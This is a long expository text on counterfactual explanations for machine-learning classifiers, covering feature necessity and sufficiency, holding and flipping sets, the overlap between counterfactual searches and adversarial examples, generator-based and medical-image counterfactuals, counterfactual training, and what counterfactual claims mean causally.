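Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, point out that Halpern's definition differs slightly from this one, because it tests a cause while holding other variables only at their actual values. If two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest and one match is enough to burn it down, neither match alone is a cause, but the two together are. By the same rule, x2 and x3 together are a cause of the approval, and x2 alone is only part of one. Chockler and Halpern also prove that if features can change independently and some change would reverse the decision, every minimal sufficient set contains part of a cause. Under those conditions, a minimal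 sufficient set needs no separate test for necessity in this weaker sense.

### The first experiments

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues argue that counterfactual methods look for necessary features while LIME and SHAP measure sufficiency, so a good explanation needs both. They tested this on 200 inputs from each of three datasets about income or credit. They ranked the features with LIME and SHAP, then used DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues to search for one to eight counterfactuals per input.

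| Dataset | Features | Necessity of the top-ranked features | Sufficiency of the top-ranked features, with DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 20 | below 50% for each of the top three, often below 30% | near 0 |
| Adult Income | 8 | low, but less so than in German Credit | near 0 |
| LendingClub | 8 | almost 100% for LIME's top feature with one counterfactual, lower with more | below 20% |

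LendingClub is the exception because of one dominant feature, the loan grade, which the lending company assigns partly from the borrower's credit score. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of the inputs and SHAP for 73%. The grade's measured necessity falls when more counterfactuals are requested, partly because it has only seven levels, so changing it alone can give at most six distinct counterfactuals when eight are requested.

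The sufficiency measure has a similar weakness. It rises when fewer counterfactuals are found with the top feature held fixed, whether because the decision is hard to change or because the search failed. On LendingClub, it was higher with the method of Wachter and colleagues because that method often failed to find several distinct counterfactuals under this constraint.

They conclude that the top features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. In German Credit, changing the features outside the top three produced counterfactuals almost every time, but this compares changing 17 features together with changing one alone. Changing the top features together raised necessity, though even changing all three didn't produce every counterfactual when they asked for more than one. Sufficiency stayed low when they held all three fixed. Higher-scoring features were generally more necessary than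 lower-scoring ones, except for LIME's second-ranked feature in Adult Income, usually education. The results are good evidence that a top-ranked feature seldom controls a decision alone, but not that LIME and SHAP picked the wrong features.

The rankings also differed. In German Credit, the correlation between DiCE's change frequencies and the scores from LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 for every number of counterfactuals tested, and sometimes negative. For 98% of the inputs, DiCE's two most important features were the number of existing credits and the number of people the applicant had to support, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th. Some of this disagreement probably comes from counting every change equally, however small or unnecessary, rather than from a difference between necessity and sufficiency.

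### A hospital model with 222 features

The same paper examines a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. Its 222 features include 13 measures from triage (the first assessment of how urgent a case is), 9 demographic details and 200 possible complaints. DiCE's frequencies ranked the triage measures highest, LIME the complaints, and SHAP the demographic details. Someone who looked only at LIME might conclude that the model hardly used race or gender, but DiCE showed that changing demographic details could change the prediction.

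Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. For about 26% of the patients, that third feature was the severity level the triage nurse assigned. This is the paper's clearest example of a ranking failing, because each test changed one feature and the lower-ranked one had more effect.

Sufficiency was again near zero. When asked for eight counterfactuals per patient, DiCE found 68% of them whether or not a top feature was frozen.

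### Later tests

Later studies used different measures, so they are not exact replications. Albini, Sharma and colleagues checked whether the output changes more when higher-scoring features change, and less when those features keep their values. Versions of SHAP with different background data performed about equally well. Scoring features by how often they change in counterfactuals worked less well unless the counterfactuals were sparse.

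Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability*, tested the necessity and sufficiency of features in models that predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas, using data from more than 200 drilled prospects. They didn't use DiCE to search for counterfactuals, because it struggles with sparse data that have many features. To measure necessity, they varied one feature in small steps and counted how often the prediction changed. To measure sufficiency, they copied a feature's value from a site with one prediction into sites with the other and counted how many predictions switched. In some cases, a feature that LIME or SHAP ranked above another scored lower than it on necessity or sufficiency.

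*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports that many common explanation methods don't reliably identify necessary or sufficient features. This supports the earlier warning against treating a high score as proof that a feature is either one. It gives less support to the specific percentages, which depend on the search method and the number of counterfactuals.

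### Sets that hold a decision and sets that flip it

Testing features one at a time misses what they do together. Call a set of features a holding set if its values guarantee the decision, and a flipping set if changing only its features can reverse the decision. In the notation of Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, with z standing for other possible values,

$$S \text{ holds if } F(x_S; z_{\text{rest}}) = F(x) \text{ for every } z, \qquad T \text{ flips if } F(x_{\text{rest}}; z_T) \ne F(x) \text{ for some } z.$$

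Take the rule from the section on feature scores,

$$F = x_1 \text{ and } \bigl(x_2 \text{ or } (x_3 \text{ and } x_4)\bigr),$$

with all four features at 1, so the model approves. The minimal holding sets, from which no feature can be dropped, are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. The minimal flipping sets are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}.

Either list determines the other. A holding set must share at least one feature with every flipping set, since otherwise one could flip the decision without changing any feature in the holding set. It must therefore contain feature 1, to overlap with {1}, and either feature 2 or both 3 and 4, to overlap with {2, 3} and {2, 4}. That gives {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. Likewise, a flipping set must share a feature with both of these holding sets, so it needs either feature 1 alone or feature 2 together with 3 or 4.

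The proof for any model is short:

1. A set S holds the decision exactly when no change to the features outside S can flip it.
2. That is true exactly when no minimal flipping set lies entirely outside S.
3. So S holds exactly when it shares a feature with every minimal flipping set, and the minimal sets that do this are the minimal holding sets.
4. The same argument with the roles reversed gives the flipping sets.

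Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, proved this duality for machine-learning explanations. They call holding sets abductive explanations, which answer "why?", and flipping sets contrastive explanations, which answer "why not?". Their proof uses Raymond Reiter's 1980s result on diagnosing faults. The input's values contradict the statement that the model decides otherwise. Minimal holding sets are the smallest groups of values that keep the contradiction, and minimal flipping sets are the smallest groups whose removal resolves it. The researchers used this link to develop the first algorithm for listing all minimal holding sets.

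*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states one consequence as a separate result: a feature belongs to some minimal holding set if and only if it belongs to some minimal flipping set. So the same features matter to a decision whichever list is used.

The duality also explains why single features do so badly on both tests. A feature is sufficient alone only if it belongs to every flipping set, and it can flip the decision alone only if it belongs to every holding set. In the example, x1 is necessary and no feature is sufficient. A feature that fails both tests can still deserve a high rank. Feature x2 fails both, but it is one of the two features in the smallest holding set, and the Shapley values for the decision, with an all-zeros baseline, rank it second with 3/12.

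### How many features it takes

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva computed both kinds of set for 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with an average of 27 features. Each set is minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped from it, though a different, smaller set may exist.

| Average size (median in brackets) | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping set | 1.97 (1) | 2.06 (1) |
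| Holding set | 9.04 (8) | 19.73 (15) |

Changing one feature was usually enough to flip a decision, but keeping the decision the same required freezing many. The low sufficiency of one to three frozen features is therefore to be expected even with a good ranking.

It is also harder to prove that a set holds the decision, because that means ruling out every possible change to the other features, while a single changed input can show that a set flips it. Bassan and colleagues studied additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature. With continuous features, finding the smallest set of either kind is easy if those functions are smooth curves. If they are neural networks or boosted trees, no known algorithm is fast in every case. So if DiCE finds no counterfactual with a feature frozen, that doesn't prove the feature is sufficient.

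Flipping sets show that some new values would reverse the decision, but not which ones, and Amgoud and Cooper object that this is generally no use to a person. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva specify the new values. If the model above refused an applicant with the values (1, 0, 1, 0), this kind of explanation would be that changing x4 to 1 and keeping x1 and x3 at 1 leads to approval, whatever x2 is.

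The first step is to find a flipping set and a changed input that gets the new decision. The second is to find a holding set for the changed input that includes the flipping set. The resulting explanation covers a group of inputs, whereas an ordinary counterfactual covers one. It adds more when more features are free to vary. On average, the person had to keep about 8 other features fixed for boosted trees, but about 21 for neural networks, which left few free to vary.

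### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, propose the two notions as the common basis of feature attributions, if-then rules and counterfactuals. They start from a factor c, such as "income above £40,000", and a decision y:

$$PS(c, y) = \Pr(F = y \mid c), \qquad PN(c, y) = \Pr(c \mid F = y).$$

A factor's probability of sufficiency is how often inputs that have it get the decision, and its probability of necessity is how often inputs that get the decision have it. In the two-feature model, every approved input has x1 of at least 0.889 and x2 of at least 0.5, so both factors have a necessity of 100%. If all inputs are equally likely, the x1 factor has a sufficiency of 25% and the x2 factor about 6%.

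Watson and colleagues define a feature's necessity for an outcome as the share of cases with that outcome that have the feature. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues measure something different, because their test involves changing the input. Watson and colleagues show how much the definition matters with a table of 100 loan applicants. Of the 50 with a degree, 5 got the loan, and of the 50 without one, 10 did. By their definition, the necessity of a degree for approval is 1/3, because 5 of the 15 successful applicants had one. If necessity means the chance of refusal without a degree, it is 4/5. But 9 in 10 graduates were refused too, so the 4/5 mostly reflects how few people got loans.

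In Watson and colleagues' framework, a counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that is sufficient for the other decision. The framework also covers Shapley values, because v(S), the model's output when the features in S keep their values, is the probability that those values are sufficient. A feature's Shapley value is then the average amount it adds to that probability when it joins a set. Watson and colleagues prefer to report the sets, because averaging over all of them hides which ones matter.

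Watson and colleagues criticise Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues for assuming that features are independent, an assumption the earlier paper acknowledges. Their framework lets the user choose a distribution in which features depend on each other. However, it reduces every output to one of two outcomes, so it can't distinguish an applicant just above the threshold from one far above it unless the user adds more thresholds. Their claim that necessity and sufficiency are the building blocks of all successful explanations is therefore too strong, since some people want to know how much a feature changed the score.

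### Five types of counterfactual

Amgoud and Cooper's five types come from nine axioms, or desirable properties, which can't all hold at once. Their example is a model that chooses an outing from the weather and a friend's favourite activity. It picks the beach if the day is hot. It picks the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema.

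The table applies their five types to a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, for which the model picks the mountain.

| Type | What it identifies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | values that every input with this decision has | none (for the beach: hot) |
| Local necessary | values of this input whose replacement always changes the decision | mild; climbing |
| Global sufficient | values that rule out this decision for every input | hot; reading; freezing with climbing |
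| Local sufficient, sceptical | the same, using only values that this input lacks | hot; reading |
| Local sufficient, credulous | new values that change the decision for this input | hot; freezing; reading; skiing |

"Freezing" appears in the last row but does not appear alone in the two rows above it, because a freezing day with a friend who likes skiing also leads to a trip to the mountain. "Sufficient" here means sufficient to produce a different decision, whereas Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues use it to mean sufficient to keep the original one.

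Amgoud and Cooper prove that no explanation method can have all three of these properties at once. It always returns an explanation, it uses only values that differ from the input's, and it guarantees that any input with those values gets a different decision. For example, a model might approve only when exactly one of two binary features is 1. It refuses (0, 0), and changing either feature to 1 gets an approval. But neither change guarantees approval for every input, because the model also refuses (1, 1). Changing both features doesn't work either, because it produces (1, 1).

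According to their analysis, nearly all existing methods produce the credulous type, which always exists but guarantees a new decision only for this input. They favour necessary reasons where these exist, because people tend to prefer short explanations. This is a reasonable inference from psychology, but they didn't test it on users.

### Whether the two methods are complementary

A counterfactual can show sufficiency or necessity, depending on which decision one is explaining. Watson and colleagues and Amgoud and Cooper both describe ordinary counterfactuals as sufficient for the other decision. The same change also shows that the original values were necessary, at least jointly, for the original decision. It is therefore too simple to say that counterfactuals cover necessity and attributions cover sufficiency.

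Shapley values also combine both notions. Switching a feature first tests whether it is sufficient on its own, and switching it last tests whether it is necessary. In the logical example, switching x1 flips the decision in 14 orders. x1 comes last in 6 of these and first in none, so its high score owes more to necessity than to sufficiency.

The disagreements between rankings are weak evidence for the claim. If they came from the difference between necessity and sufficiency, methods of the same type should agree. But LIME and SHAP had almost no correlation on the hospital data. In German Credit, the frequencies from the method of Wachter and colleagues agreed more with LIME and SHAP than with the frequencies from DiCE. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues also found agreement across the two types, with a strong correlation between minimal flipping sets and SHAP's explanations.

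A complete list of flipping sets makes a list of holding sets redundant, but complete lists can be very long. For the boosted trees that Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva tested, listing every closest counterfactual took more than five minutes for 428 of the 3,755 predictions, and the finished lists had up to 17,697 entries. A person usually sees only one or two explanations, so it helps to see one of each kind. In the logical example, someone who learns only that changing x1 flips the decision knows that x1 is in every holding set, but not that adding x2 completes one. If they learn only that x1 and x2 hold the decision, they know that every flip must change x1 or x2, but not that changing x1 is enough.

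## Telling an explanation from an adversarial example

In the tabular models that Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva tested, changing one feature was usually enough to flip a decision. The same is often true of image classifiers, where a feature is a single pixel. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) describes an experiment in which changing one pixel made a neural network misclassify most of the test images. Each altered image is a valid and very sparse counterfactual, but it gives a person almost no idea why the network classified the original as it did.

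Security researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Some are physical objects. Timo Freiesleben, in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, mentions a 3-D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle.

### One search, two purposes

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare the two searches formally. On the left is the loss of Wachter and colleagues, and on the right is an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner:

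$$\underbrace{\min_{c}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(c)-y\bigr)^2 + d(x,c)}_{\text{counterfactual}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\min_{a\,\in\,[0,1]^n}\; \kappa\,\ell(a) + d(x,a)}_{\text{adversarial example}}$$

Both formulas add a penalty on the model's output to the distance from the original input x. In the attack, ℓ is a loss that falls to zero once the model predicts the attacker's chosen class, κ is the weight on that loss, and each of the n features must stay between 0 and 1.

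DeepFool, another attack, looks for the shortest straight-line step across the decision boundary. For a linear model, it uses the same formula that gives the closest counterfactual by Euclidean distance. On the approved input (1, 1) of the two-feature model, DeepFool lowers x1 by 0.106 and x2 by 0.024, as the counterfactual search did.

The overlap causes more trouble for images because they have so many features. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains about 200,000 numbers. Suppose a linear model gives each of them a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, and the score is again 0.05 above the threshold. Changing every number by 0.00025 in the right direction lowers the score by 200,000 × 0.001 × 0.00025 = 0.05. That change is about a sixteenth of one level on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 with the usual 256 levels, which is too small for anyone to see.

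Real classifiers aren't linear, and researchers disagree about why they are so easy to fool. Freiesleben points out that training images cover a tiny part of the input space. The nearest input that the model classifies differently is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the model is unreliable on such inputs.

### Where to draw the line

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but argued that attacks usually spread small changes over many features, and that the altered images are too unrealistic to describe a possible world. Browne and Swift reject both distinctions, because the one-pixel attack changes a single feature and some adversarial pictures still work after being printed and photographed with a poor camera.

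Verma and colleagues distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples because their aims differ. An attacker wants a change that nobody notices, while an explanation should change few features and resemble real data. Freiesleben objects that these aims belong to the user, not to the changed input. An attacker may also want a realistic input, because it is harder to spot, and researchers have used the sum of absolute changes to measure distance for both purposes.

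Freiesleben proposes that an adversarial example must be an input the model gets wrong, while a counterfactual can be one it gets right or wrong. Suppose a digit classifier never made a mistake. Starting from an image of a 3, a search could still find the closest image that it classifies as a 9, and that image would really show a 9. This classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same. Freiesleben adds a smaller difference, which is that a counterfactual has to be the closest input with another decision, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose.

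This is a good definition of an adversarial example, but it doesn't identify the counterfactuals that explain something. Suppose the classifier labels a 6 as a 0, and adding invisible noise changes the label to 6. The new label is correct, so the noisy image isn't adversarial by this definition, but the noise is no more informative than other noise.

The definition also requires a true label. Browne and Swift note that when a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the decision has no independent truth to match. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. She has tricked the bank, but we can't say whether approval is the wrong output for those feature values without first deciding who ought to get a loan.

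Browne and Swift think an explanation differs from an adversarial example in that the changed features mean something to people. A list of pixel values is mathematically no different from a list of incomes and ages, but people can reason about income and not about the redness of one pixel. They suggest explaining image classifiers through the network's internal features, if researchers can work out what those features represent. In their invented example, a network would have labelled a building as a car if a hidden unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active.

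The pets example counts against this criterion as a definition of an attack, since the number of pets is a meaningful feature. The criterion works better as a condition for an explanation. A developer who found that two extra pets get a loan approved would learn something important about the model, even though an applicant could use the same fact to cheat.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) comes close to what Browne and Swift had in mind. Its method changes an image along one learned direction at a time and checks whether the classifier's decision flips. The paper tests this on a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, using a public dictionary of 6,144 directions. Some of the directions that flipped the decision changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence, while others changed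 the rail tracks or added graffiti.

The automatic names for these directions were unreliable. The direction called "bin" changed the car body, and the one called "tracks" stood for a central view down a receding track, not for rails in general. Bender and colleagues discovered this by comparing images before and after each change. They then retrained the classifier to ignore the tracks, which raised its average accuracy across combinations of car type and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2% and removed about a fifth of the remaining errors.

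### How similar the answers are

Pawelczyk and colleagues worked out when counterfactual methods and adversarial attacks return the same modified input. They assume the score is linear near the original input and distance is Euclidean. Under these assumptions, both searches move the input in the same direction along the gradient and can differ only in how far they move it.

The two-feature model shows the difference. With squared Euclidean distance, the method of Wachter and colleagues covers this share of the way to its target score:

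$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2 + 1/\lambda}, \qquad \lVert w\rVert^2 = 0.2125.$$

With the threshold as the target, the share of the distance covered is 68% at λ = 10, 95.5% at λ = 100 and 99.5% at λ = 1,000. DeepFool covers the full distance, so the two methods' answers converge as λ grows.

For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues derive an upper limit on the distance between the counterfactual explanation and the adversarial example. The limit is lower when the input's score is close to the target and when the score changes slowly with the features. Applicants near the boundary therefore get nearly the same result from an explanation method as from an attack.

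They checked the limits on three datasets: Adult (income), COMPAS (bail decisions) and German Credit. Every pair of answers stayed within its limit, although the limits were loose for Adult, where the score changes steeply. They also computed rank correlations to see whether the methods changed the same features. The table gives the averages for neural networks. The "generator-based" methods search only among inputs that a model of the data can produce.

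| Attack | COMPAS: Wachter's method | COMPAS: generator-based counterfactual | Adult: Wachter's method | Adult: generator-based counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Generator-based attack | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

The generator-based attack agrees almost perfectly with the generator-based explanation, and less well with Wachter's method, the explanation method that best matches the other attacks. Where a method searches therefore matters more than whether it was designed as an attack. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two generator-based methods solve the same problem if they use the same generator and are allowed to change every feature.

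Pawelczyk and colleagues count the output of an attack method as adversarial once the prediction flips, whatever the true label is, so their experiments don't show that most counterfactuals are errors. They also allow every feature to change, including age and race, which removes one of the constraints that usually distinguish recourse from an attack. The results show that the algorithms are interchangeable under those conditions. *ATEX-CF* (2026) puts this to use in a method for models that classify items in a network. The method borrows attack techniques to find links whose addition would change the decision.

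### Counterfactuals with no connection to real data

A prediction can also flip because of an accident of training. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) shows a random forest that predicts one class in a small pocket inside a region of the other, although the pocket contains no training examples. A search that ends in the pocket returns a valid counterfactual that no training data support.

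To address this, they require a counterfactual to be justified, meaning that a continuous path connects it to a training example the model classifies correctly, and the model gives every point on the path the same decision as the counterfactual. Since nobody can check infinitely many points, they sample many inputs and look for a chain of short steps through them.

They applied this test to the region around each input, out to the nearest correctly classified example of the other class. Depending on the dataset and model, between 29% and 81% of inputs had at least one unjustified counterfactual in that region. The 81% came from data on reoffending, where on average 27% of the nearby inputs that received the other decision were unjustified.

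Actual search methods did better than those figures suggest. Laugel and colleagues tested three of them on the inputs most at risk, where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of the results were justified, but on a small dataset of iris flowers, only 63% were for two of the methods. Methods that moved farther from the input seemed to avoid the pockets more often, so requiring the closest counterfactual may make the problem worse.

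A justified counterfactual can still be absurd. In a linear model, a straight line between any two refused inputs never crosses the boundary, so a nineteen-year-old with forty years of employment would pass the test. Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples may pass it too. The test catches isolated pockets, but a developer needs another check for realism.

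Zaidi, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Transition Graphs*, measured how often realism and validity conflict. They used existing recordings of 34 volunteers making six kinds of hand movement in a sensor glove, and trained a classifier for each of the 15 pairs of movements. They then tried to turn typical recordings of one movement in a pair into the other. Two methods edited the signal by following gradients or weakening part of it, and flipped the classifier's decision in 84% and 83% of attempts. Two others replaced stretches of the signal with stretches from real recordings, and flipped it in only 19% and 30%.

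The successful edits were often unrealistic. For the change between handling a clothes peg and turning a large cube clockwise, one gradient method's results were about 50 units from typical recordings of the target movement. A replacement method's results were about 6 units away, but it flipped only 5% of those cases. Replacing stretches of signal doesn't guarantee realism either. In one example, it made the finger joints jump in ways no hand can.

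Any correctly classified recording of the target movement is already a realistic counterfactual, so Zaidi and colleagues go too far in concluding that the replacement methods fail where no realistic path exists. The low success rates show that swapping selected stretches often isn't enough. The study also covers only one dataset, and its finding that the easiest movements to tell apart are the hardest to convert isn't statistically significant (p = 0.18).

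### Searching inside an image generator

The usual way to avoid invisible noise is to search among images that a generator can produce. A generator turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. If it is well trained, small changes to the code produce changes a person would recognise, such as a wider smile, and few codes produce noise.

Goldwasser and Hooker use the simplest version of this search. With E for the encoder, which finds the code of an image, and G for the generator, the steps are:

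1. Encode the original image as z = E(x).
2. Generate the image G(z) and run the classifier on it.
3. If the score hasn't reached the target, move the code a small step along the gradient, z ← z + η ∇f(G(z)), and return to step 2.
4. When it has, G(z) is the counterfactual.

The method is called Counterfactual Attacks because it is an ordinary gradient attack applied to the code instead of the pixels. It has no distance penalty to tune. The search starts at the original image and stops at the target, and a developer can view the images in between.

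For handwritten digits, they used a generator with 64 numbers in place of 784 pixels. The classifier had misread one 6 as a 0, and the search got it to read a 6 by lengthening the stroke at the top left. Other searches turned a 4 into a 9 by curling and extending its left prong, and a 0 into an 8 by squeezing its middle and adding a bar. They trained another generator, StyleGAN3, on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. For a classifier that detects smiling, the counterfactuals added or removed a smile, sometimes so subtly that a viewer has to look closely to see the change.

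A person can understand changes like these, which pixel searches rarely produce. But the evidence is mainly selected pictures, since Goldwasser and Hooker aimed for a method that is easy to use and didn't compare it with a wide range of others. Their search also closely resembles the generator-based attack that Pawelczyk and colleagues studied, so realism alone doesn't stop a counterfactual from being adversarial. A generated face can be realistic and still be misclassified, for example if the classifier labels it as smiling when it plainly isn't.

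### What the generator adds and hides

Goldwasser and Hooker concede that their counterfactuals are "only as good as the generative model". For some photographs, StyleGAN3 changed the person's profile, eyes or hair when it encoded and regenerated the image, before the search for a counterfactual began. A viewer who compares the counterfactual with the original photograph can't tell these changes from the ones that flipped the decision. Comparing it with the regenerated original would avoid this confusion.

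A more serious problem with restricting the search is that it may be unable to show which features the model uses. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in real data. A generator then needs only one number z to produce (z, z), and a search of its outputs ends at the realistic counterfactual found earlier, just below (0.909, 0.909). If we replace the weights 0.45 and 0.10 with 0.55 and 0, the model ignores x2, but the counterfactual stays the same. Both features change equally because the generator produces only equal values, so no search of its outputs could distinguish the two models.

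Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that using a generator to explain a classifier means explaining one black box with another. They want audits of medical classifiers to expose any small, medically meaningless change to a scan that makes the classifier report disease. A generator trained on real scans tends to rule out such changes.

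Some methods deliberately filter out adversarial changes. *DocVCE*, which explains classifiers of scanned documents, reports that guiding a generator directly with the classifier's gradient still tends to produce adversarial examples. Its method therefore compares each patch of that gradient with a gradient based on what the generator has learned about the target class, and discards the patches where the two point in very different directions. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) describes another filter, which adds noise to the image and then removes it. Filtering makes the pictures clearer, but a developer who sees only the filtered result won't learn how strongly the classifier responds to noise.

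That response may reflect real patterns in the data. Freiesleben cites work by Ilyas and colleagues, who found that adversarial examples exploit patterns that help predict the class but that people don't notice or use. On this account, the noise is a faithful explanation, though people can't read it. They can read the smile, but it may leave out part of what the model relies on.

Kelly and colleagues avoid generators. To explain why a classifier called a scan healthy, they find the most similar scan that it called diseased. They then take a minimal set of that scan's pixels that keeps the diseased label when the rest are blanked out. This resembles a holding set, but they test it against one blank background instead of every possible background. They choose a small rectangle in the healthy scan and move its pixels step by step towards the values in that set, enlarging the rectangle if the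 decision doesn't flip.

They tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions that classifiers had labelled negative, and report that the edited images stayed closer to the originals than those produced by generators. In one scan, the classifier had missed a real tumour, and a tiny edit changed its answer. The edit needn't look like disease. That is acceptable for an audit, but a patient could easily mistake the edit for a picture of what a tumour looks like.

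He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, leave the classifier out. They learn what differs between images of healthy people and of patients, and swap only those differences. They present independence from the classifier's biases as an advantage, which it is for studying the disease. But the counterfactual image would stay the same if a hospital replaced its classifier with a different one, so it can't explain either classifier's decision. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) puts faithfulness to the model ahead of realism because counterfactuals can look convincing and still not match how the model decides.

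### Training models to have plausible counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) notes that it is attacks on undefended models that often produce imperceptible noise. This suggests changing the model instead of the search. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals while a model is learning and penalise it when they are implausible. Their training objective is, in outline,

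$$\min_\theta\; \text{classification loss} + \lambda_1\bigl[E(x^+) - E(c)\bigr] + \lambda_2\,\text{adversarial loss} + \lambda_3\,\text{size penalty}.$$

θ is the model's weights, c is a finished counterfactual, and x⁺ is a real example of the counterfactual's target class. E is the negative of the model's raw output for that class. Minimising the bracket raises the output for the real example and lowers it for the counterfactual, so implausible inputs become less effective at reaching the class. As counterfactuals grow more like real examples, the two effects cancel. The size penalty keeps the values of E from growing too large.

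The adversarial loss reuses unfinished counterfactuals from the same search. Altmeyer and colleagues treat one as an adversarial example if no feature has changed by more than a set amount, and train the model to keep the original label for it. They know that this differs from Freiesleben's definition. This practical rule needs no new labels, but its cut-off is arbitrary. With a limit of 0.1, the two-feature model's counterfactual that lowers both features by 0.091 would count as adversarial, but the one that lowers only x1, by 0.111, would not.

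They compared this training with conventional training on nine datasets, four of them artificial. The table shows the other five. Implausibility is a counterfactual's average distance from real examples of the target class. Cost is the distance to a counterfactual when some features are held fixed, namely age in the tabular data and the top and bottom rows of pixels in the digits.

| Dataset | Reduction in implausibility | Reduction in cost |
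|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | no significant change | no significant change |
| California housing | 11% | 44% |
| Credit-card default | 10% | −18% (cost rose) |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 66% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6% | −35% (cost rose) |

Gains in plausibility were modest on real data and larger on some artificial datasets, reaching up to 59%. Altmeyer and colleagues also report that the models became more robust to attacks. The main comparison is with conventional training, so it doesn't show whether the method beats ordinary adversarial training, which earlier work had already linked to more meaningful counterfactuals.

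They used Integrated Gradients to check whether the models had come to rely less on the protected features. Sensitivity to those features fell on eight of the nine datasets but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on Give Me Some Credit, even though that dataset had the largest reduction in cost. The attribution and the counterfactuals therefore give different impressions of the same model.

Counterfactuals for the digits are farther from the originals after retraining because the search can no longer use the tiny, meaningless edits that change a conventionally trained network's answer. It has to change the digit itself. A short distance to the nearest counterfactual can therefore be a sign of a fragile model rather than a good explanation. Only someone who controls the model can retrain it, so an outside auditor has to explain the model as it is, including its sensitivity to noise.

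## What "if the input had been different" means

Each counterfactual in the earlier sections is a claim that the model returns the other decision when given a particular changed input. Anyone with access to the model can check this. A refused applicant who reads "if your income had been £40,000, you would have been approved" will probably take it as a claim about their own life. But a higher income would have changed other things in their life too, including some that the bank records.

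### One refused applicant

Suppose a bank's model adds income and savings, both in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone whose total is at least 60. The model rejects an applicant who earns 30 and has saved 20. Savings depend partly on income. Each person's savings are half their income plus an amount that reflects their other circumstances, such as rent or an inheritance. For this applicant, that amount is 5.

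Changing only the income gives an input with an income of 40 and savings of 20. The claim about the model is that it approves this input, which is true however income and savings are related. The claim about the applicant, that they would have been approved on an income of 40, is also true, but they would then have saved 25 rather than 20. Their total would have been 65, so a smaller raise would have been enough.

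In other circumstances the claim about the applicant is false. Suppose the better-paid job is in an expensive city, and the applicant's savings fall by 50p for every extra pound earned. With an income of 40 they would have saved only 15, and the total of 55 would still have been too low for approval. They would have needed an income of 50. The model is the same in both cases and still approves an income of 40 with savings of 20, so testing the model can't show which case is the real one.

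Researchers who estimate the effects of treatments and policies also use counterfactuals, usually to make claims about the world. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, define a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue. Research on causal effects starts from the "if" and might estimate here that a raise of 10 increases savings by 5. A counterfactual explanation starts from the outcome, here the approval, and works back to the "if". Causal research also tends to report averages over groups because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, but a developer can run the same applicant through a model with different inputs as often as they like.

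Shmueli and colleagues classify the relationships behind counterfactual explanations as correlations, which is right about what the model learned from its training data. But changing an input causes the model's output to change, so the explanation describes a causal relationship in the model even when it describes only a correlation in the world.

### The most similar world

The best-known theory of counterfactual sentences comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) summarises it, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when, among the possible worlds where A happens, B happens in all those most similar to ours. A possible world is a complete way things could have been.

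The theory explains why adding a condition to the "if" part can change the answer. A match would have lit if someone had struck it, because the most similar worlds in which someone strikes it contain oxygen. It would not have lit if someone had struck it in a room without oxygen. Similarly, the bank's model would have approved the application if income had been 40 and savings had stayed the same, but not if income had been 40 and savings 10.

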